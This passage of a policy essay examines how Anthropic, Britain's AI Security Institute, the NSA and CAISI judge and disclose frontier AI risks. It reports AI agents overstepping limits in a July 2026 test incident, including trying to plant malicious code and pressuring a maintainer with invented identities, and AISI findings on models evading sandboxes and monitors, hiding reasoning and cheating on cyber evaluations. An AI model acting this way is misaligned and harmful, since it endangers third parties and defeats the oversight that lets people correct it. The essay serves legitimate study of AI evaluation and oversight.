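The graders estimated that the model helped people do three weeks' work in about two working days. But the plans were not very feasible, and the best-rated report came from a team with expertise in bacteriophages. Anthropic found that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but made "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing barely relevant papers and overestimating how new ideas were.

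Anthropic's conclusion follows from those findings if the test is whether a model can replace a rare expert, because a team that works seven times faster but can't tell a good idea from a bad one still needs someone who can. The conclusion is much less clear if the test is whether a model gives significant help, as it was until 2026. The Next Web reports that the threshold for new weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and that Anthropic changed this to "functionally substitute" between its February and August risk reports. In August the company acknowledged that its models might already give significant uplift to the relevant people without meeting the new threshold. Under the old wording, it would have been hard for Anthropic to say in November that a stronger model had not crossed the threshold.

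The change has a reasonable defence. "Significantly help" is vague, and almost any good research tool would eventually satisfy it. Under the new wording, the test is whether the model removes a specific obstacle. But within a year, the developer set the threshold, changed it and then judged that its own model did not meet it.

The new wording also leaves plenty of room for judgement, as the fuller evidence on Mythos 5.1 shows. Experts rated how much that model helped them on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). Two chemistry experts rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. The biologists' median score was 2. No expert has yet given any model a 4, the rating closest to the CB-2 definition. This is probably the best single argument for Anthropic's position, but it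 rests on a small panel whose members disagreed by most of the scale.

Other evidence from 5.1 points towards substitution. In the Frontier Design Group's exercise, five teams used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams included plant disease specialists and three relied on general microbiologists. The specialist teams did slightly better overall, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of report apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The Group concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, and Anthropic agreed. The result doesn't contradict the ruling, because the specialists were PhD-level biologists rather than world-leading experts, and five teams are too few to settle much. But a more worried reader could have quoted it to support the opposite verdict.

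Mowshowitz agreed with the ruling on 5.2. He wrote that the improvements were modest and seemed unlikely to have taken the model across the threshold. But he objected to the method. He described such assessments as "ultimately a function of vibes", in which the company gathers data, sees that the numbers have gone up, and decides whether they have gone up enough. He wanted to know what higher number would have crossed the threshold. He also doubted that the method would detect a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

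The first complaint is hard to answer. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Even when it has set numbers in advance, they don't determine whether a model has crossed one. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks for which Anthropic considered anything above 0.80 notable. It scored 0.58 on the virology test with images, where human experts averaged 0.221. Anthropic concluded from these results and its other evidence that the model "may" have crossed the lower threshold. That caution is defensible because the tests are imperfect, but it means outsiders can't predict Anthropic's verdict from the scores.

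Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had got the answer wrong on a different threshold, the one for automated research, which includes a doubling of the pace of progress. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The two measures may differ, because Anthropic specifies that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling progress. But METR's estimate gave readers an outside figure to compare with the threshold, whereas on biology Mowshowitz was working mainly from Anthropic's own account.

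The ruling on whether Mythos 5.2 had crossed CB-2 may have mattered more to governments than to the model's users. Anthropic had already chosen to restrict Mythos 5.1's help with a wider range of biological research, even though it judged that model to be below CB-2. If Anthropic had found that 5.2 crossed the threshold, policymakers would also have received the recommendations it had promised them.

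### How well the published reasoning holds up

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, researchers at the non-profit SaferAI scored the commitments in twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs its decisions. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

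Risk analysis and evaluation, the area closest to interpretation, was the weakest. Even that composite of best practices scored only 39% on it. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most frameworks used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development, and left it unclear who would make the final decision or could veto it. Only Anthropic described in detail a role similar to chief risk officer. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

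These scores measure written promises, and a company may behave better or worse than its document suggests. The scores also depend on the scoring criteria, which come from an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos and colleagues. Campos is also one of the scorers. He and his co-authors on the study acknowledge that low marks may be natural in a young field, and they published their reasons for all 780 individual scores so that others could dispute them. Anthropic's score is out of date, because the company issued five new versions of its policy between February and July 2026. That pace illustrates the study's concern that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible revision from a weakened commitment unless the company explains each change.

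A low score for a framework does not show that any particular verdict was wrong, and reviews of individual verdicts are rarer. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report which argued that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models automating research was very low. METR saw non-public material and did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. It maintained that finding in an updated review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The risk could still have been very low, but a minister who relied on the published verdict would have been relying on an argument that informed outsiders found insufficient.

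Anthropic had changed its threshold for automated research by August, according to the contents list of its *Risk Report* (2026). Under the July policy, the threshold is met if a model could replace the company's researchers at no more than five times the cost, or if progress doubles and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. These criteria give critics something more definite to dispute, as Mowshowitz did in November.

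Anthropic's own model, Mythos 5, spent 24 minutes reviewing the August draft of the company's report and judged it candid and largely faithful to what the company knew. It also wrote that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports", and that the company had removed an informative incident that it could have described in general terms. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said it would have been worthwhile, given more time, to address some of them in greater detail, but it still published the report. A company's own model is a poor substitute for an independent reviewer, but this one had access to internal records that most outsiders never see.

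### What the law requires

Developers no longer publish all of their accounts of evaluation results voluntarily. Anthropic's policy is voluntary, but the company keeps a separate compliance framework for California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to demonstrate that they comply with the EU AI Act. The developer's account reaches different readers under each set of rules.

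| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the assessment | The developer | The developer |
| Who receives it | The European Commission's AI Office, which gets the framework and a report on each model | The public; the state's Office of Emergency Services also gets summaries of risks from models in use inside the company |
| What the public sees | Summaries, where these are needed to assess or reduce the risk | The framework, and a report with each new frontier model, with redactions for trade secrets and security |
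| Who can challenge it | The AI Office, which can demand information and evaluate a model itself | The state's Attorney General, in court |

The European approach narrows the developer's discretion more. Officials can read the full reasoning and ask questions about it, and the Code expects companies to bring in independent external evaluators, with certain exceptions. But citizens see less, so they have to trust that officials are asking good questions.

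California relies more on publicity. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, though the SaferAI researchers note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

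If California's Attorney General doubted the ruling on Mythos 5.2, he would have to show that Anthropic had broken its own rules or misled the public. Anthropic could point to the feasibility scores, the graders' comments and the definition of CB-2 to argue that it had applied its published test in good faith. It would very probably win, even if another group of experts would have reached a different verdict. His case would be much easier if Anthropic had skipped a test it had promised to run, or had reported 3 out of 10 when the graders gave 6.

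SB 53 constrains what a company does with its results more than what it concludes from them. A company must publicly explain a material revision, such as the change to the CB-2 threshold, but no official has to approve the explanation. The fines may even discourage precision, because a company that promises stronger safeguards "as appropriate" is harder to catch in a violation than one that promises them when a score passes 0.80.

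## The case for a government testing institute

The British government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 to study frontier AI models from within government. AISI says its mission is to "equip governments with a scientific understanding" of the risks, and it studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. Like a developer, it often has access to a model before release, but it has no model of its own to sell.

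### What a state tester can offer

AISI gives ministers specialists within government to consult when they doubt a company's verdict on its own model. According to its own updates, AISI had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024 and had recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with drawing top technical people into government, although it pays less than the private sector.

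A government institute has no product to sell, which matters most when it chooses what to test. Developers set their own thresholds, and Anthropic reworded one of its thresholds in the same year that it judged its model had not reached it. The AI Security Institute argued in 2024 that outside testers have legitimacy because they are free of such conflicts of interest, including when they decide which risks to examine.

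AISI also does much of its writing before it receives a model. Staff draft the methods, the scoring and the headline statements they expect to make, and colleagues review the draft. Staff then have less to improvise under a tight release date and somewhat less freedom in how they interpret the results, though outsiders can check whether they kept to the drafts only if AISI publishes them.

Because the AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models from competing companies, it can make comparisons that a single developer would struggle to make. In 2026 AISI reported that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on its cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A legislator can use this figure to estimate roughly when anyone might be able to download an ability that a company now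 keeps behind safeguards. But AISI cautioned that the figure does not predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps made by Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

A government tester can also use secret information. A company can measure whether its model writes working attack code, but it may not know which hostile groups currently lack that skill. The government may know, and the AI Security Institute says that only state-backed evaluators can build such information into tests.

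The government has interests of its own. Ministers want AI companies to invest in Britain, and they like to announce that Britain leads the world in testing them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help British testing firms become trusted suppliers, in an industry that the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. There is a good case for that, since AISI already publishes the testing software that several other institutes use. But a duty to promote the testing industry would give AISI a stake in how much testing people think they need.

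### How the findings travel

AISI usually reports its results to the developer first. It aims to do this before the model's release, so that the company can, for example, strengthen its safeguards against a particular attack. In return, AISI asks for a version of the model without safeguards, the ability to train it further, regular talks with the company's own testers, and a guarantee that the company will not log AISI's tests. Companies agree to this voluntarily. AISI has announced collaborations with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Besides testing models, it has tried to defeat frontier companies' internal monitoring systems. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say it has found dozens of vulnerabilities before release. The public sees very little of this work, although it may be where AISI has the most direct effect on safety.

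AISI is part of a government department, so ministers can hear from it without waiting for a publication. In November it wrote directly to the Prime Minister.

AISI's main partner on cyber findings is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on defending their networks. The two bodies published joint advice on 30 March 2026 about how defenders can use AI. The following month, AISI reported that Mythos Preview could break into weakly defended systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that AISI accompanied this result with basic advice on installing updates, controlling access, configuring systems securely and keeping good logs. A small firm can follow this advice without understanding how the model was tested.

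AISI also shares work with other governments. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in 2026 they assessed the cyber abilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3. For the public, AISI usually publishes a short blog post, often with a technical report attached.

### Zero Energy

Zero Energy simulates a company network with stronger security controls than the one in AISI's April test. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, according to results AISI published on 1 December. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the newer model broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing.

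The arithmetic for ten failures also works for twelve successes. If the model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of 12 straight successes is *p*^12. Setting that to 0.05 gives a 95% lower bound on the success rate of 0.05^(1/12), or about 78%. If AISI left any unfinished runs out of its count, the true rate could be lower. The testers' effort is less of a concern here than with the ten failures, because a model that succeeds 12 times can do the task.

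The AI Security Institute concluded that cyber capability had advanced rapidly since April. The best evidence is that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the range. A criminal group could also afford many attempts, even if a typical run cost ten times as much as the quickest.

The result does not predict how the model would perform against real companies, because the safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. The lack of defenders probably matters a lot for a bank, whose security staff would have had at least five hours to notice an intruder, but it matters much less for a small firm with nobody monitoring its network. The importance of the head start is harder to judge because it depends on how much of the attack the model was able to skip. The result also cannot be used to rank developers, because AISI had tested only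 OpenAI's models on this range, though it expected to test other companies' models later.

On the same day, the NCSC wrote in its own account, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". This is a claim about risk, whereas AISI had measured a hazard. The NCSC is better placed than AISI to assess risk because it knows who attacks British networks and how well their owners defend them. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security fixes within hours. Both steps would be sensible even if the head start explained part of AISI's result.

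### The monitorability report

AISI published the second report on 2 December. It covers monitoring AI models rather than testing what damage they could do. Companies increasingly let AI agents work for hours without supervision, and they often use a second model to review the agent's actions and written reasoning. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

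AISI had predicted in May that monitoring models would become harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues checked the prediction against AISI's pre-deployment tests in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026). They found that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the main figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

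| What AISI measured | Earlier models | Recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest mathematics problems solved without writing out the working, by the time a strong competition student would need | About 6 minutes | About 40 minutes (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Share of attempts to get out of a simulated sandbox that succeeded without raising an alarm | Under 15% | 45% (Claude Mythos 5.2); 32% (a newer model, code-named Derwent) |

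The mathematics result matters because reviewers learn less from a model's written reasoning if the model can do hard work without writing its reasoning down. In a related test, AISI told models to leave certain things out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but they still struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words.

Mythos 5.2 escaped its sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach, without being noticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried. It refused to try in 64% of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of the total. The 45% figure better describes what could happen if someone found a way to stop the model refusing. The 16% figure is closer to how this version behaved when testers asked it to escape. Neither figure measures how the model behaves when nobody asks it to escape.

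Other details of the test limit the claim. AISI tested a pre-release version with safeguards off, in the weakest of its simulated sandboxes. The monitor could see only the model's actions, not its reasoning, and it caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated steps. AISI has no figures for how often models hide their reasoning in ordinary use. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but it saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself.

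These qualifications make the sandbox figure a poor estimate of present danger. The trend is better evidence, because AISI reported the same measure for several models and found higher rates in the recent ones. But readers cannot use the headline figures to compare refusal rates or methods across models, and AISI did not disclose who made Derwent. It gives every pre-release exercise a code name to protect companies' confidential information. Early access probably justifies this anonymity, but citizens can learn about a worrying result without learning which company should be held accountable.

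### Why AISI does not certify models

In October 2024 the AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote that the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to act as certification, meaning confident assurance that a particular system is safe. AISI did not know, for example, whether its testers could draw out everything a determined attacker could. It instead offered a "snapshot" of a model's abilities and weaknesses.

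The position does not seem to have changed. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It had also found that giving agents more computing power changed how capable they appeared and how fast the frontier seemed to move. The December primer describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood. AISI's accompanying *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that "Alignment is not solved", meaning that developers cannot yet guarantee that models will behave as intended.

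AISI has worked on safety cases, which are more modest than certificates. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, with evidence for each step so that a critic can attack the weakest one. In November 2024, AISI published a template for the simplest kind, an "inability" argument, in which a developer shows that a model is safe from cyber misuse because it isn't good enough at hacking. That argument would be very hard to make for a model that has solved Zero Energy. The developer would have to rely on safeguards or monitoring, where the evidence is less settled. So certifying a leading model may be harder now than in 2024, even though testers know much more.

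Because AISI does not certify models, a minister deciding whether to allow one into hospitals gets a snapshot of test results when she wants a yes or a no. A company can also mention in its publicity that AISI tested its model, and some readers will take that as approval. But issuing certificates prematurely would be worse, because a developer could cite one in its defence after an accident.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose a form of certification that avoids most of this problem. The UK Accreditation Service would certify that testing firms are competent, using requirements that AISI helped to write. A tester's competence is much easier to establish than a model's safety.

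### Seventeen days without new models

The most serious objection to relying on AISI is that its access to models depends on goodwill. In September 2026 it learned that a foreign government could interrupt that access. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, announcing that only some American organisations could use it. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, called the request the second blow to the institute that month.

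The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates US cyber policy. A senior American official said that the US wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, and that this was the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

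On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the decision and that companies could again give AISI models before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried the news, though the White House and the two companies had not immediately responded to questions about it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the loss of access and its return, based on the dates of the two newspaper reports. The gap was probably longer for Anthropic, because it had withheld Mythos 5.1 earlier in September.

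AISI kept working in the meantime. On 28 September it published findings on GPT-6 Astra, which had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Access also resumed in practice, since the December monitorability report includes pre-release tests of Mythos 5.2. The episode therefore did limited damage to AISI's record, but it did more to undermine the idea that a British minister can count on an independent account of a new model before its public release.

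Parliament could require companies to submit models for testing as a condition of selling them in Britain. Such a law would help if a company lost interest in cooperating, but the company was not the main obstacle here. Under the law, OpenAI would have faced a British order to share a model and an American request to withhold it, and it might have responded by delaying the British release, leaving AISI still waiting.

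Another reply is that AISI can do a lot without early access. It can test models after release, study open-weight models that no government can withhold, and develop methods for other testers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri add that, because Britain is not one of the two AI superpowers, it may be able to act as an honest broker in technical disputes. All of this is useful, but none of it replaces a warning before release. Early access matters most for cyber abilities, because defenders need time to fix weaknesses before attackers get the same tool.

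### The July 2026 incident

AISI's own testing went wrong a few weeks before the dispute over access. On 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data flows out of a research system and found that AI agents under test had been acting against real people and organisations on the internet. The institute stopped the tests within about an hour. It made the incident public on 4 August, as Cyber Daily reported.

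AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that the institute ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models, and that agents went beyond their task in 10 of those runs, taking 19 separate actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the volunteer maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

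Several of the causes were AISI's own choices. It had given the agents open internet access, switched off the developers' cyber filters and set no explicit limits on what they could do online. It had judged this acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit the decision quickly enough. In some runs, a mistake also led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended task. The mistake doesn't fully explain what happened, because some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI set out five possible contributing factors in a 35-page technical report.

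Critics can fairly object that a body responsible for warning the public about dangerous models exposed strangers to one. The usual reply is that somebody has to find out what these models do, and that a test is a better place to do so than after release. AISI made this argument itself, calling the episode "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover". That reading is generous, because the institute had not designed the exercise to look for such behaviour, and general security monitoring caught it only after it had gone on for up to three days. AISI has a reputation to protect when its own conduct is in question, much as a developer does.

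AISI's disclosure was nonetheless unusually detailed. It published the number of runs, named the models and described its own errors, which gave critics most of the material they needed. Staff now have to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default. AISI also said it would introduce monitoring that can block an agent's actions in real time, and more checks that agents can solve a task in the intended way. The setup error in Zero Energy suggests that its checks still miss errors.

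By October the institute had reported on its security changes and the remaining work. AISI also investigated why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did (AISI, 2026), while Anthropic analysed the model separately. In August, AISI said it intended to work with METR on an independent review of AISI's own part in the incident, and the two were still discussing the review's scope. AISI was also reviewing its past evaluations for similar behaviour because it did not yet know whether the July incident was the first.

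## The case for security agencies and classified results

Being as open as AISI was about its July incident can also help attackers. If a model finds a way into a common type of server, criminals can use a full account of the test to learn where to look, and foreign rivals can use it to learn which research is worth stealing. A security agency can receive the whole result in secret, compare it with its knowledge of real attackers, and, without revealing the method, warn the people who need to act.

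In the United States, the obvious candidate is the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's most sensitive networks and breaks other countries' codes. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, describes it as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models for weaknesses and handle a sudden encryption crisis. The NSA's intelligence can also change what a result means. For example, the agency reports that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, which a tester with only a model's score wouldn't know. Because of this collection, even a weakness that nobody can exploit for years is a reason to act now.

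Secrecy also stops outsiders from finding mistakes. And the NSA has its own interests, because a flaw in widely used encryption threatens American secrets but may also help the agency read foreign ones. Two discoveries about cryptography, made public within a week of each other, show how much difference secrecy makes.

### One discovery published, another withheld

Encryption depends on mathematical problems that are very hard to solve without a key. RSA, one of the most common methods, depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and elliptic curve cryptography depends on a different problem. A large quantum computer could solve both, so the US standards agency NIST has issued "post-quantum" standards based on other mathematics.

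On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published research on lattices, the mathematics behind some of those newer standards. It described a theoretical attack that would require a quantum computer. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had shared the work with outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing it. Security experts soon objected to the alarm it caused, noting that useful quantum computers are still years away and that the work did not affect RSA. Anthropic had also written that the results had no practical consequences for today's systems. Because the research was public, anyone with the right training could check whether the mathematics justified the alarm.

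Only a small circle of people could do that with the other discovery. On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed findings that affected some encryption now in use. Three days later the companies identified themselves in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The flaws had always existed, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and were unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies said the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public.

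They withheld their methods, the names of the algorithms and the exact dates of the discoveries. They also restricted access to the findings and began adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop similar attacks. They had promptly told the US government, which advised them on "what to disclose and when".

The case for withholding the method is unusually strong here. A researcher who finds a bug in a program normally keeps quiet until the maker has fixed it, which may take weeks. A flaw in the mathematics behind a type of encryption can't be fixed, so every system that relies on it has to change to a different type, which can take years. Publishing the method would let attackers use it throughout that time. VandeHei reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that some intelligence officials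 feared China would steal the work.

However, withholding a method does not stop adversaries from finding it themselves. The companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had argued that week that slowing legitimate research would not stop others from making similar discoveries. Secrecy also delays defenders. According to VandeHei, companies and officials had been discussing the problem privately since the summer. In December, the NSA warned that organisations buying equipment without quantum-resistant protection might later have to replace it at great cost. Those that bought such equipment in the autumn did not know the matter had become more urgent.

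### How Britain's cyber agency vouched for the finding

On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, told journalists that the discovery was "new" and "valid". *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. He did say it was separate from Anthropic's lattice research, which many people had assumed was the reason for the American warning. He said questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA".

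Whitehouse's word carried some weight, because the NCSC employs specialists who could recognise a bad proof. But the agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse did not explain how anyone had verified it. British experts may have checked the mathematics themselves or relied on American checks. The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026) reports that the Prime Minister's office then endorsed the NSA's assessment too. A reader might have counted three government confirmations, though perhaps the evidence had been examined only once.

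The best public evidence for the finding came on 5 December, when it emerged that two competing companies had separately found weaknesses. The companies did not specify whether they had found the same weaknesses, which makes this evidence weaker than it first appears.

The organisations that knew the secret agreed that most people were in no immediate danger, but they had different timetables for moving to post-quantum encryption.

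| Who | Description of the threat | Timetable |
|---|---|---|
| NSA, writing alone | "Significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information | Operators of the most sensitive US networks should "immediately accelerate" |
| NSA and two other US agencies | No "immediate and widespread threat" | Existing US deadlines, mostly 2030 to 2035 |
| NCSC | No immediate threat; criminals unlikely to be able to exploit it | Unchanged, with the highest-priority systems due by the end of 2030 |
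| Anthropic and OpenAI | No immediate threat to the public | Their own systems by mid-2027, down from several years |

The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the NSA's notice with the joint notice issued the same day. The two notices are compatible if their readers have different secrets to protect. Suppose a ministry takes until 2030 to change its encryption, and its cables must stay secret for 20 years. An adversary who copies a cable in 2029 and learns to read it in 2045 still does damage. The same adversary would gain nothing from a shopper's card number that expired in 2031. A worked example like this in the notices would have shown readers which warning applied to them without revealing anything about the discovery.

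### How markets filled the gap

On the evening of 2 December, Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed and that "it's a big deal". *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces his advice to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Bitcoin uses elliptic curves to authorise payments.

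Bitcoin's price was already falling. *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning* (Torpey, 2026) reports that after the posts it dropped by as much as 14%, from about $59,300 to a low near $50,900 the next morning. The whole cryptocurrency market lost about $200 billion in 24 hours. By Saturday, bitcoin was trading at around $43,300. The companies' joint statement lifted it to nearly $44,700, but the gain had gone by mid-afternoon, according to The Rupture Brief.

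Whether the sellers overreacted depends on whether the weakness affects elliptic curves, and nobody who knew would tell them. A single sentence could have reassured them if it doesn't, but naming the algorithm might have caused an even bigger fall if it does. The statement that there was no immediate threat to "the public" was little help to somebody deciding whether to hold an asset for ten years. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) offered some reassurance by reporting that RSA-2048, a common version of RSA, remained unbroken, but it left elliptic curves in doubt.

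The NSA's guidance may have added to the confusion. It told operators of sensitive networks to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that websites and cryptocurrencies use. Matishak and Martin point out that the agency did not say these methods were broken, and that it does not approve any of them for such networks anyway. Readers looking for clues could easily mistake an existing rule for a new finding.

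The damage may outlast one week's price changes. Sabin (2026), in *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again*, describes the episode as part of a familiar pattern around AI breakthroughs and quotes the complaint, "Imagine doing this about a natural disaster." People who hear that something is urgent, but not what it is or whether it affects them, may pay less attention next time. The secrecy also gave an advantage to anyone briefed privately, because they could judge the public hints better than the people trading on them.

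These points don't justify publishing the attack. Naming the algorithm is a harder case, because it would narrow an attacker's search but also help defenders decide which systems to replace first. Officials had much less reason to withhold how they had checked the finding, or to leave unexplained why two official notices differed.

### When CAISI published its results

American officials had recently been much more open about testing. CAISI, a testing centre within the Commerce Department's NIST, published evaluations of Chinese models, including scores that outsiders could compare with ministers' claims about them.

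In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek: R1, a later version called R1-0528, and V3.1. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in NIST's announcement that American AI dominated and DeepSeek trailed far behind. The scores, which CAISI published again that December beside those of another Chinese model, show that "far behind" was fair for hacking but misleading for the results as a whole. V3.1 solved 40% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, while OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 73.5%. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, V3.1 scored 89.0% and GPT-5 scored 89.8%. V3.1 also beat Anthropic's Opus 4 on three of the eight tests and OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, on six.

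The other Chinese model was Kimi K2 Thinking, made by Moonshot AI. CAISI found it only a modest improvement on V3.1, and also measured how often it agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points (about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English) and how many people had downloaded it. A Commerce Department can reasonably want both measurements, but they are more relevant to influence and competition than to whether a model could help someone cause serious harm. A reader who sees them beside hacking scores may take the whole report as a judgment about safety.

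CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, had the more precise headline that the model was "about 8 months" behind the frontier. CAISI reported these scores, among others.

| Subject | Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Software | PortBench | 44% | 60% | 78% |
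| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Mathematics | Three competition tests | 96–97% | 92–95% | 96–100% |

To turn scores like these into months, CAISI used item response theory, a method borrowed from school examinations. Each model has an unknown ability θ, and each task has an unknown difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), which is 50% when ability equals difficulty and higher when ability is greater. CAISI estimated these values from the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests, then put the abilities on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task.

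V4 scored 800 on that scale, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 had a 50% chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would therefore succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. CAISI drew one trend line through the best American models and another through the best Chinese ones, and found the Chinese line roughly eight months behind. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

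CAISI, an American agency, committed to its set of tests in advance, so it could not have picked them after seeing where the Chinese model scored badly. DeepSeek chose which results to report, and by its figures V4 was only about two months behind. CAISI's result still depends on how it weighted the tests. It gave each of the five subjects equal weight, so its only hacking test counted as much as the three mathematics tests together. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on one of the science tests. Its deficit came from hacking, software and abstract reasoning.

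Critics could also object that CAISI did not measure V4 at its best. CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, which is good evidence that the model was running properly. This is weaker evidence that the hacking tests showed V4's full ability, because those results also depend on the model's tools and how long it may work. CAISI gave the models the same software and a fixed budget, which makes the comparison fair but may understate what a patient attacker could achieve. It also estimated V4's hacking score from a subset of the tasks.

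For anyone worried about misuse, the method's most important limitation is its assumption that one number can describe a model's ability, even if the model is excellent at mathematics and mediocre at hacking. An official who wants to know when criminals will be able to download a strong hacking model needs the hacking result, not an average across five subjects. AISI's cyber tests put V4 and another Chinese model only four to seven months behind closed models. CAISI also gave a margin of error for each model's ability (28 points either way for V4) but none for its eight-month estimate.

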